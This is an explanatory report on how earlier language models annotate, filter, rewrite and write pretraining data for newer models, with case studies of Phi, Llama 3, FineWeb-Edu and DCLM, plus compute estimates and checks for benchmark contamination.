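# Earlier AI models as writers and filters of the pretraining data of new ones

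## How a training corpus is built and where earlier models enter

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one in stages, the first and longest of which is pretraining. In this stage, the model predicts the next token of a very large body of text, the corpus, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make the right token more probable. A token is the unit of text a model processes, roughly three quarters of an English word. A modern corpus holds trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web.

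In recent years developers have also used existing models, their own or another developer's, to prepare the corpus. These predecessor models grade web pages, rewrite them, or write new text. If a predecessor chose or wrote much of a new model's training text, whether AI "trained" the new model is a matter of definition. The definition matters because some policy proposals would ban AI systems that improve AI systems, and a broad reading of such a ban would cover much ordinary data preparation.

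This report is about pretraining, where the role of earlier models is less obvious because the raw material starts out as ordinary web pages. In the later stage, post-training, developers use sample answers and judgements of answers to teach the model to follow instructions. Models have a large and openly acknowledged role in that stage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes most of Llama 3's post-training data as model-generated.

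### From the crawl to the final phase

An invented example is a page on a retired railway engineer's website that explains why rails used to have gaps between them: steel expands in the heat, and an 18-metre rail grows by about six millimetres when it warms by 30 degrees. A menu, a cookie notice and two anecdotes about a stationmaster surround the explanation.

A web page first has to get into a crawl, a collection of pages that a program saves as it follows links. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public collection of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face processed 96 of those snapshots. The researchers tested most steps by ablation, which meant training pairs of small models that differed only in their data and comparing the scores.

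The next step, text extraction, turns a page's code into plain text. Common Crawl supplies a text version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus. They extracted the text again with a better tool, and models trained on the new text were better. They then applied a blocklist of adult sites, a small classifier that recognises English, and rules against repetitive text. About 36 trillion tokens remained. The engineer's page would pass these filters, and the extraction would probably have removed its menu.

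Deduplication removes copies, usually with a method called MinHash, which reduces each document to numerical fingerprints of its short word sequences and treats two documents as copies when enough fingerprints match. If a forum for rail enthusiasts has pasted in the engineer's page, only one copy stays. Deduplication can go wrong. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, 4 trillion tokens remained and the data had barely improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text they kept was worse than the nine tenths they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and worked much better.

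Filtering then removes bad pages. The simplest filters are rules written by people. For example, a rule might drop a document if no more than 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, or if two thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Rules of this kind reduced FineWeb from 20 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. They catch junk but cannot distinguish an engineer's explanation from a fluent page of nonsense, so developers use learned filters for that.

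After filtering, the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use. The Llama Team used roughly 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. To choose this mix, they trained small models on each candidate mix and used the results to predict the large model's performance. They also sorted web pages by topic and removed some pages on topics that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment.

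The main training run comes next. For the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, the run covered 15.6 trillion tokens and used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. During the run, the team kept adjusting the data mix, adding mathematics and recent web pages and cutting back material it had come to consider poor. The model then trained on about 800 billion more tokens to learn to handle longer documents.

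In the final phase, annealing, the developer shrinks each adjustment to the model towards zero and raises the share of the best text. The Llama Team say this phase lasted 40 million tokens. That would be fewer than three training steps at 16 million tokens each, so the figure may be a slip for 40 billion, the amount they used in their annealing experiments on a smaller model. Text used in this phase can affect the model more than its volume suggests. Annealing on the training problems of two mathematics benchmarks raised the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0 percent on one and 6.4 percent on the other, although the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

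### Learned filters before 2023

Developers used software to rank web pages for training before they used chat models to do it. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI relied on people's votes to select pages. Its WebText corpus consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained on an extended version of WebText, and in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* they call the threshold a heuristic for whether people found a link interesting or useful.

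For GPT-3, OpenAI switched to a machine-learned filter. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a logistic regression, a very simple statistical classifier, to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from raw Common Crawl pages. The classifier scored every page in the crawl from 0 to 1, and they kept a page if a random draw from a Pareto distribution (with shape parameter 9) exceeded one minus its score. With the software function they name, the probability of keeping a page with score *s* is (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. That is 100 percent for a score of 1, 42 percent for 0.9, less than 3 percent for 0.5, and 1 in 512 for 0. They deliberately kept some low-scoring pages so that the corpus would include text unlike the reference collections.

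The crawl shrank from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, and *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) also gives the reduction as about 98.7 percent. By 2020, then, a classifier was already discarding most of the web pages a model might have trained on. It learned to favour pages that resembled those Reddit users had voted up, Wikipedia articles and books, so its standard did not come from a language model.

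The builders of the CC-100 corpus scored pages with an n-gram language model, which does little more than count short sequences of words, and kept the pages to which it assigned a high probability. A language model was thus filtering training data for later language models years before chatbots were available for the task. The builders had trained it on Wikipedia, so it still favored pages that resembled Wikipedia. The approach had mixed results. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* cites a 2020 finding that models trained on a corpus filtered this way did worse on certain tasks than models trained on the unfiltered crawl.

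Newer filters take their standard from a written description of a good page. A developer writes the description in ordinary language, and a large model decides how it applies to each sample page, as Llama 2 did for Llama 3.

### Annotator, rewriter, writer

An earlier model can enter the pipeline in three places, and the engineer's page fares differently in each.

As an **annotator**, the predecessor grades some hundreds of thousands of sample pages on a scale chosen by the developer, perhaps 0 to 5 for educational value. The engineer's page might get a 3 because its explanation is sound but it says too much about the stationmaster. The developer then trains a quality classifier, a small model that takes little compute to run, to reproduce the grades, and runs it over the whole crawl. In all likelihood the engineer's page was never in the sample, and only the classifier scores it. If the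 page reaches the cut-off, it enters the corpus as the engineer wrote it, though it might have been excluded without the predecessor's grades.

Filters can also judge units of text smaller than a page. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label 20,000 documents line by line and trained a small classifier on the labels. Such a filter could delete the cookie notice and keep the line that mentions six millimetres.

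As a **rewriter**, the model receives the page itself and an instruction to restate it in another form. This is called rephrasing, and the page is the seed document. The output might be a question about why old railway lines had gaps, followed by a tidy answer that includes the figure but probably leaves out the stationmaster. The model writes new sentences, but the facts still come from the engineer, provided the model copied them correctly.

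Developers rephrase documents because strict filters leave them short of text. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filters behind corpora such as FineWeb's educational subset remove 90 percent of the data, which makes it hard to gather enough for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. The rewriter can be small, since the seed document supplies the knowledge. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) found that rewriters with 8 billion parameters did only marginally better than rewriters with 3 billion. It also calls rephrasing the dominant approach of 2025. DatologyAI sells data curation and so has an interest in that claim, though its finding on rewriter size does little to promote an expensive product.

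As a **writer**, the model gets only a topic or a short prompt. If the developer asks for a textbook section on thermal expansion, the model writes it from what it learned in training. It may well use railway gaps as an example, because many pages mention them, but it isn't given the engineer's page. If it gets the expansion of steel wrong, the prompt contains no source to correct the error. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known product of this method. The DatologyAI team lists its drawbacks as the cost of a large generator, gaps in coverage and invented facts.

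"Generator" covers both the rewriter and the writer, and synthetic text is what either of them produces. The distinction between the two is not sharp, because a seed can be anything from a subject heading to a complete document. For the open corpus Cosmopedia, for example, a model called Mixtral wrote over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories from prompts derived from web pages. The distinction between generator and annotator is clearer, because a page written by a human remains human text after it passes a filter, whether a person or a model selected it.

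### What training and generation cost

Two rules of thumb make it possible to compare the work a predecessor does with the training run it serves. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that passing one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much again. Hence:

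training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

generation FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

For grading and rewriting, the second formula counts both input and output tokens. Brown and colleagues used the same two values to tabulate the computation behind GPT-3, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) still uses them for large models. For Llama 3, 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total the Llama Team reports. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

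Both formulas leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Under the fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, attention would add about 4 percent to the compute estimate for the largest Llama 3 model on passages of 8,192 tokens, and about two thirds on passages of 131,072. Most web pages are short, so the simple formulas are accurate enough for preparing a corpus.

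A small classifier filters the crawl because running the annotator over all of it would take too much compute. Penedo and colleagues used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters as their annotator. By the second formula, running it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would have taken 2 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the 400 trillion operations a second that the Llama Team got from each H100 in their main run, that is nearly 1.5 million chip-hours. It is also almost four times the compute needed to train a new 70-billion-parameter model on the 1.3 trillion tokens that survived the filter.

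So the large model graded only 460,000 pages. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per page, this took about 45 chip-hours by the same arithmetic, or perhaps 100 including the instructions and the written grades. The small classifier then scored all 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 chip-hours. The large model used a tiny share of the total computation, but its grades trained the classifier that selected the 9 percent of the text to keep, so FLOP are a poor guide to an annotator's influence.

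Generators cannot save compute in this way, because they have to produce every token of synthetic text themselves, but the total can still be small compared with training. If an 8-billion-parameter model rewrites a trillion tokens of web text into another trillion, it uses about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, a little over 1 percent of the compute needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model on the result. The share of chip-hours would be higher, because a model generates text one token at a time, which keeps chips less busy than training does. If a 405-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, it would use two thirds as much compute as the training.

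## Phi: training text written by larger models

Microsoft trained its Phi series of small language models partly, and at times mostly, on text written by larger models. The series began in June 2023 with phi-1, which writes short Python programs, and by December 2024 had reached phi-4, a general model with 14 billion parameters. In that time, the amount of model-written training text grew from about one billion tokens to several hundred billion. The developers also alternated between using more and less human writing alongside it.

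### phi-1's grader and textbook author

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) that public code makes poor teaching material. Many Python files make no sense without other files, many only set parameters, and the interesting algorithms are often in badly documented functions. The team wanted text with the qualities of a good textbook and used two of OpenAI's models to get it.

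Gunasekar and colleagues started with over 35 million files and samples, about 35 billion tokens, from a public code archive called The Stack and the question site Stack Overflow. GPT-4 graded about 100,000 of them, or 0.3 percent, for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. In the published examples, a file of functions that calculate distances between vectors ranks high, and a class that only sets a text-editor plugin's starting variables ranks low. The team then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the grade from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a file. An older code model, CodeGen, supplied the embeddings, so the filter depended on two earlier models. It kept about 6 billion tokens. The team describes GPT-4's role as merely a way to spare people tedious annotation.

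GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks, which alternate explanation with code. One sample explains what a singular matrix is and then gives a function that tests for one. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises with solutions, totaling about 180 million tokens. The team pretrained the model on the filtered code and the textbooks, then fine-tuned it on the exercises in a short second stage of training.

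They measured progress on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The model gets a function's name and a description of what it should do, and has one attempt to write the code.

| Training text | Parameters | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 350 million | 12.19% |
| Filtered code | 350 million | 17.68% |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 350 million | 20.12% |
| Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 350 million | 45% |
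| Filtered code and textbooks | 1.3 billion | 29% |
| Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises (phi-1) | 1.3 billion | 50.6% |

The first three scores correspond to 20, 29 and 33 solved problems. The model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving after about 200 billion tokens. The model trained on filtered code solved nine more problems after training for little more than a third as long. Adding the textbooks raised the total by another four, which could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on the exercises had a much larger effect, raising the larger model's score from 29 percent to 50.6 percent in seven hours.

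When a large model writes training text for a tiny one, as GPT-3.5 did for phi-1, generating the text can take nearly as much compute as pretraining. For a model as large as Llama 3, generation takes little compute compared with training. By the rules of thumb given earlier, pretraining phi-1 on 51 billion tokens took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, and at that size it would have used 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write a billion tokens.

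### Forcing variety

Language models tend to produce probable continuations, so a model given the same request many times will write much the same textbook each time. Even with small changes to the instructions, the same concepts and solutions recur. Gunasekar and colleagues, who built phi-1, borrowed a remedy from TinyStories, an earlier collection of model-written stories in which each prompt included a few random words that the story had to use. For the textbooks, they varied the topic and the intended reader, since a lesson on thermal expansion for ten-year-olds will differ from one for bridge engineers without further instruction. For the exercises, they mainly constrained the name of the function. They withheld other details of the method for proprietary reasons and conceded that nobody had a good way to measure how varied such a dataset is.

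Three months later, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) described phi-1.5 in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. They selected 20,000 topics from areas including science, daily life and "theory of mind" (the understanding that other people have their own thoughts), and used them to generate about 20 billion tokens of text. That is about a million tokens per topic, the length of several long novels. A topic list alone could hardly keep that much text from repeating itself, and the team also put samples of web text into the prompts to make the output more varied.

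### From almost no web text to mostly web text

phi-1.5 has 1.3 billion parameters, like phi-1, but Microsoft intended it for common-sense reasoning in ordinary language. The only human-written text in its training data was the 6 billion tokens of filtered code left over from phi-1. Since 80 percent of its training came from the new synthetic text, people had written only about a sixth of what it trained on.

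To test what the synthetic text contributed, Li and colleagues trained a second model on only filtered web pages and code, and a third on a mixture of that data and the synthetic text. On GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school arithmetic problems, the model trained without synthetic text scored below 3 percent, no better than guessing. phi-1.5 scored 40.2 percent and the mixture model 44.6, both by writing small programs to get the answer. On HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues say arguably relies more on memorised knowledge, the three models scored within a point of each other. The synthetic text thus helped a great deal with step-by-step problems but hardly at all with problems that required knowledge of the world. The mixture model's small lead over phi-1.5 is harder to interpret because the mixture model trained on twice as many tokens.

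The near absence of web text also affected how the model wrote. Li and colleagues gave several models the opening of a story in which an AI has just become self-aware. Falcon-7B, which was trained on web data, continued the story with a plan to kill people, and phi-1.5 produced what reads like a textbook passage on theory of mind. phi-1.5 also passed 47 of 86 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, while Falcon-7B and Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model each passed fewer than 20.

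Microsoft soon returned to using web pages, however. Microsoft Research's December 2023 blog post *Phi-2* describes a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, from repeated passes over synthetic text and web pages filtered for educational value. The developers also started from phi-1.5 and embedded "its knowledge" in the new model, but the post does not explain how. If they did this by reusing phi-1.5's parameters, phi-2 got more than training text from its predecessor.

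*Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two phases of pretraining. The first used mostly web pages. The second combined the most strictly filtered of those pages with synthetic text meant to teach logical reasoning and various niche skills. The filter deliberately removed facts. Microsoft's example is the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day, which might be useful to a very large model but would take up room that a small one needs for reasoning.

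The smallest phi-3 model, with 3.8 billion parameters, came close to GPT-3.5 on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, at 68.8 percent against 71.4. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, it scored 64.0 against 85.8. Microsoft attributed the low TriviaQA score to the model's size, since a small model cannot store much factual knowledge. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter phi-3 scored lower still, at 58.1, while Mistral 7B, a model of about the same size from another company, scored 75.2. Removing factual material such as football results from the training data presumably contributed.

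### phi-4's synthetic text

With phi-4 the balance swung back towards synthetic text. In pretraining, the model processed about 10 trillion tokens, which Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, break down as follows:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
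| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources, such as books and academic papers | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

At least 55 percent of the training text was therefore model-written, and the true share is higher, because the code includes an unspecified amount of synthetic code. Models also helped select the 15 percent that was ordinary web pages, since the classifiers that picked them were trained on about a million grades given by a language model. The synthetic text came in 50 broad types, which Abdin and colleagues say total about 400 billion tokens. That matches neither the 290 billion in the synthetic row nor the 580 billion in the first two rows combined.

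Phi's developers use so much synthetic text because they argue it is easier to learn from. A person who writes up a solution to a mathematics problem may put the answer first, having worked it out on scrap paper. A model in training then has to predict the answer before it has seen any of the reasoning. When a language model writes the solution, it produces each token from the ones before it, so another model can learn to predict each token from the same context. Synthetic text also resembles the chat answers the finished model will have to give. If a fact appears only in the style of a web forum, the model may treat it as unlikely to come up in a chat.

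One type of dataset consists of reading-comprehension exercises based on scientific papers. The team first chose seeds by filtering for pages with educational potential, cutting them into passages and scoring each passage for its facts and reasoning. Tags record how complex a passage is, how obscure its facts are and whether it contains a chain of reasoning. In the example Abdin and colleagues print, the seed comes from a paper on stress and DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA.

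The generator first writes a plan for a hard exercise and then a multiple-choice question with four options. It is then instructed to criticise the question against a list of requirements. In the example, it gives its first draft a 1 for demanding outside knowledge and a 2 for the plausibility of the wrong options, and suggests adding more concepts. The second draft is about how the stress hormone cortisol might affect DNA. In its next critique, the generator rates this as still too easy for advanced undergraduates, and a third round begins.

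By then the exercise differs greatly from the seed. Meeting the requirements takes knowledge that isn't in the passage, which the generator has to supply from memory, so this method falls somewhere between rewriting a document and writing from scratch. More rounds do not guarantee a better question. In the second draft, the option marked correct is "The dynamic epigenetic role of cortisol enriches research paradigms", which no student could confirm or refute.

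Other types allow firmer checks. For code, the team ran the generated programs against tests. They also had a model write an instruction that an existing piece of code might answer, regenerated the code from that instruction, and kept the pair only if the new code closely matched the original. For questions collected from the web, they generated several independent answers. They dropped a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or too vague if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the remaining questions, they treated the most common answer as correct. Choosing answers this way catches careless mistakes but would miss an error that the model makes consistently.

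Phi-1 did well even though the text GPT-3.5 wrote for it contained many errors. Abdin and colleagues, by contrast, found that minor errors in a seed could badly damage the documents a model derived from it, so they put great effort into cleaning the web text. They also found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

### Training without web pages

Before settling on phi-4's training mixture, the team tried leaving out web pages. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, with more than 20 passes over each source, and compared it with the 14-billion-parameter phi-3. Most scores improved, by 12.1 points on HumanEval and 4.9 on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark. The TriviaQA score fell by 14.8 points, compared with 7.7 points when rewritten web pages made up half of the training text. The models trained only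 on synthetic text also made up facts more often.

The gap likely exists because obscure facts are scattered across an enormous number of web pages. Fifty types of exercise, however well prompted, will cover only some of these facts, and repeating the same 290 billion tokens adds no new ones. Rewritten pages help because each keeps some facts from its source.

The team then used shorter training runs to compare ways of dividing three quarters of the training text among synthetic text, web pages and rewritten web pages. The mixture heaviest in synthetic text beat the final choice by 0.8 points on average across eight benchmarks but scored 3.0 points lower on TriviaQA, so the team accepted a lower average for the sake of factual knowledge. After pretraining, phi-4 was within a point of the 14-billion-parameter phi-3 on TriviaQA and 8.9 points ahead on MATH. The finished model was still weak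 on obscure facts, which make up most of the SimpleQA benchmark. It scored 3.0 there, against 39.4 for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Abdin and colleagues call its teacher. The score was low partly because the team had trained phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong.

People made that trade-off, as they made most of the decisions in the series. They picked the 20,000 topics, wrote the prompts, designed the 50 types of dataset and set the proportions, and the generators wrote an enormous amount of text to those specifications. Li and colleagues concluded from the first two models that a good synthetic dataset takes more than computing power. They listed "strategic topic selection" and an understanding of the gaps in a model's knowledge among the requirements.

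Microsoft continued this approach after phi-4. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from February 2025 built on the same kind of data, though the survey is a weak source because it was compiled by machine and added to later. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) followed in April. Researchers are still refining the textbook method. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that synthetic textbooks work better in the middle stage of training when their material is organised at the level of whole books.

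### Practice exercises and test problems

phi-1's exercises have the same form as HumanEval's problems: a function name, a description and code to fill in. HumanEval had been public since 2021, so GPT-3.5 may have met its problems in training and could have passed them on in disguise. phi-1's score might then reflect contamination, the leaking of test material into training data, instead of any skill at programming.

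Gunasekar and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They searched for runs of 13 words shared between the exercises and the test problems, found matches for four test problems, and judged all four to be coincidences of phrasing. A separate group, with no access to the exercises or the final model, then wrote 50 new problems meant to be unlike anything in ordinary code, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder, an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters, scored 51. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score significantly higher, but a one-point difference on 50 problems is not significant, and phi-1 had led by 17 points on HumanEval. The results do support the more modest claim that phi-1 could perform about as well as a model twelve times its size on problems it had not seen.

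In the more informative experiment, the team compared the exercises with HumanEval's problems by meaning and code structure, deleted those that were too similar, and trained the model again. At the loosest threshold for similarity, they deleted 354,000 of the 879,500 exercises. The retrained model solved 45.1 percent of HumanEval, down from 50.6 percent but still more than the 41.5 percent that StarCoder solved when given a helpful prompt.

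phi-1's entire lead over StarCoder on HumanEval came from problems that resembled its training exercises. By the strictest definition of similarity, 71 of the 164 test problems had a close match among the exercises. phi-1 solved 81.7 percent of those 71 and 26.9 percent of the others, while StarCoder solved 57.7 and 29.0 percent. The 71 were easier for both models, but phi-1 still solved 74.6 percent of them after it was retrained without the close matches, which preserved most of its lead. Copied answers therefore cannot explain much of the score. The better explanation is that phi-1 was trained intensively on the narrow kind of task that HumanEval tests.

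For phi-2, Microsoft Research acknowledged that public benchmarks might leak into training data and pointed to similar results on the company's own private tests, which outsiders cannot check. Abdin and colleagues went further for phi-4, screening the training data against 20 benchmarks for shared runs of 13 and 7 words. The screen caught, for example, a training problem in which a new man replaces a 53-kilogram oarsman in a rowing crew. A test problem used the same crew and weight but asked a different question. If a generator had changed the oarsmen to passengers in a lift and altered the numbers, no such run of words would have remained. Abdin and colleagues admit that their methods do not reliably catch rephrased test items, a weakness that matters for a model trained so heavily on rewritten text.

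The Phi-4 Technical Report's best evidence against memorisation is a test released after the training data was collected. In November 2024 the American Mathematics Competitions, which over 150,000 students take each year, released 78 new problems. phi-4 averaged above 89 points out of 150 and outscored some much larger models. It could not have memorised the answers, though it had certainly practised on similar problems, as students do.

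phi-4 beat GPT-4o on two public benchmarks, by 80.4 to 74.6 on MATH and by 56.1 to 50.6 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. But on PhiBench, a private benchmark for which the team wrote the questions themselves, phi-4 scored 56.2 and GPT-4o scored 72.4. The team had even used PhiBench to guide phi-4's development. PhiBench also covers tasks such as debugging, so the reversal does not prove contamination, but it suggests that phi-4 surpassed its teacher only on a narrow range of problems.

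## Llama 3, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM: filters taught by a language model

For phi-1, Microsoft had GPT-4 grade a small sample of code files and trained a classifier to apply the same standard to the rest. Meta did the same with general web pages for Llama 3, using Llama 2, the previous model in the series, as the grader. Such a filter adds no text of its own, so its influence is harder to see than that of a synthetic textbook.

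### Llama 2 as the judge

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the method briefly. The team wrote down their quality requirements and instructed the chat version of Llama 2 to decide whether each of a set of cleaned web documents met them. They then trained DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of a 2019 language model, to predict those decisions, and used it to score the documents in the crawl. They also tried a faster classifier, trained to recognise text that Wikipedia might cite.

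Llama 2 labelled the training pages for the code and reasoning classifiers as well. The team adjusted the prompts to target mathematical deduction, reasoning in science and engineering, and code mixed with ordinary prose. Another classifier based on Llama 2 ranked pages in languages other than English. Mathematics, reasoning and code made up 42 percent of the final mixture, so the specialised classifiers may have mattered as much as the general one, though Meta does not say how much of that share they selected.

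When Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, it said it had used Llama 2 to help choose their data because it had found earlier Llama models "surprisingly good at identifying high-quality data". Llama 2 was much weaker than the model whose data it helped to choose. Pretraining the largest Llama 3 took almost 50 times as much compute as pretraining the largest Llama 2. A developer can use its own previous model as an annotator, without finding a stronger one, because an annotator only has to recognise a good explanation, not write one.

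Meta did not publish the prompts, the number of documents Llama 2 judged, or the share of the crawl that the classifiers discarded. The team says it tested various filter configurations but does not report scores with and without the filter. Llama 2 helped choose Llama 3's pretraining text, but outsiders cannot tell how different the text would have been without it.

Models wrote most of Llama 3's post-training data, but in Meta's account of the pretraining data Llama 2 only labels documents.

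### FineWeb-Edu's school standard

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, partly because Meta and Microsoft had used such filters only on private data. Nobody had publicly measured their effect on a whole web crawl.

For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 graded 460,000 pages sampled at random from one snapshot. It graded each page from 0 to 5, adding a point for each criterion in the prompt that the page met. A page earns its third point if it is coherent and introduces concepts relevant to a school curriculum, even if it contains some extraneous material. The fourth point is for something like a textbook chapter, and the fifth is for a page perfectly suited to teaching young children. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words before it gives the total. This additive prompt format worked best of those the team tried.

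The team wrote the prompt to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because they did not want the model to favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers. A university lecture on thermal expansion might score lower than the railway engineer's page, since the criteria for the higher points explicitly exclude material too advanced for schoolchildren.

The classifier is a linear regression on top of an embedding model. Penedo and colleagues trained it on 410,000 of the grades and checked it against the other 50,000. Its F1 score was 0.82 for judging whether a page deserved at least a 3. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving pages that were accepted. The classifier was much less reliable at predicting the exact grade. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes an Arabic version of the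 method, puts FineWeb-Edu's F1 at 0.50 when averaged over the separate grades. Confusing a 4 with a 5 doesn't change which pages enter the corpus, because that depends only on the cut-off.

A cut-off of 3 kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version, filtered and unfiltered. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing yields 25 percent, and the margin over guessing grew by half. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, needed about 300 billion.

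The size of the ARC gain is less surprising given that the prompt asks for pages suited to grade-school teaching. Penedo and colleagues also measured how the filter affected perplexity on other kinds of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
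|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia on transport | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets associated with white speakers | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets associated with African-American speakers | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Perplexity almost doubled on the first group of tweets and rose to 2.3 times its former level on the second. The prompt contains no instruction to avoid dialect, but pages that resemble school materials contain little of it. The filter also left FineWeb-Edu with proportionally more text about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. In FineWeb, the names of religions tend to appear near words such as "dating" and "singles". Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu's associations came more from history and health, which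 may be a welcome side effect.

### DCLM's word classifier

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) is a competition for datasets. The organisers supply a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fix the models and the training procedure, so entrants can change only the data. They also built their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, from the pool.

Their filter uses fastText, a classifier that scores a page by its words and, in this version, by pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers for training chat assistants. GPT-4 reportedly wrote most of it. The other half came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations. The organisers joined each question to its highest-voted answer and kept only discussions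 with at least three comments and a best answer scoring at least 5. After the usual rule-based filtering and deduplication, they kept the top-scoring tenth of the documents, about 3.8 trillion tokens.

Unlike Llama 3 and FineWeb-Edu, DCLM did not use a language model to grade web pages for its filter, but the style of a model's answers still set half of the standard. A page scores well if its wording is more like a chat assistant's or a popular forum explanation's than an ordinary web page's. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the good examples are mainly instructions and questions with answers, unlike the prose of an encyclopedia or a book. The engineer's page would probably score higher if it opened with "Why did old railway lines have gaps?" instead of the stationmaster.

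The organisers compared this filter with several others by training models with a billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each. Each model's score is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Pages from the most-linked websites | 26.1 |
| Removal of documents with similar meaning | 27.1 |
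| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| AskLLM: a language model judges each page | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Pages where that model's likeliest guesses are often right | 29.2 |
| fastText with OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 30.2 |

The organisers admit that they could not properly measure how much scores vary between identical runs, so gaps of a point may mean little. A second comparison, with 7-billion-parameter models, gave a larger difference. The score was 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia alone, 37.5 when they came from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, much as for GPT-3 in 2020, and 41.0 when they came from OpenHermes and the forum. Using answers to questions instead of the GPT-3-style mix therefore raised the score by 3.5 points. Because OpenHermes and the forum were used together, the comparison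 cannot separate GPT-4's contribution from that of the forum's Reddit users.

With better training settings, the filter also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 25.5 percent, about the level of guessing, to 38.3. Leaked test questions do not explain this kind of result, because the score of a model trained on DCLM-Baseline rose from 51.8 to 52.7 when the organisers removed matches with MMLU from the data and trained again. Making Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources a third of the mixture helped models trained on weaker web corpora, but it lowered DCLM-Baseline's score from 31.1 to 29.9.

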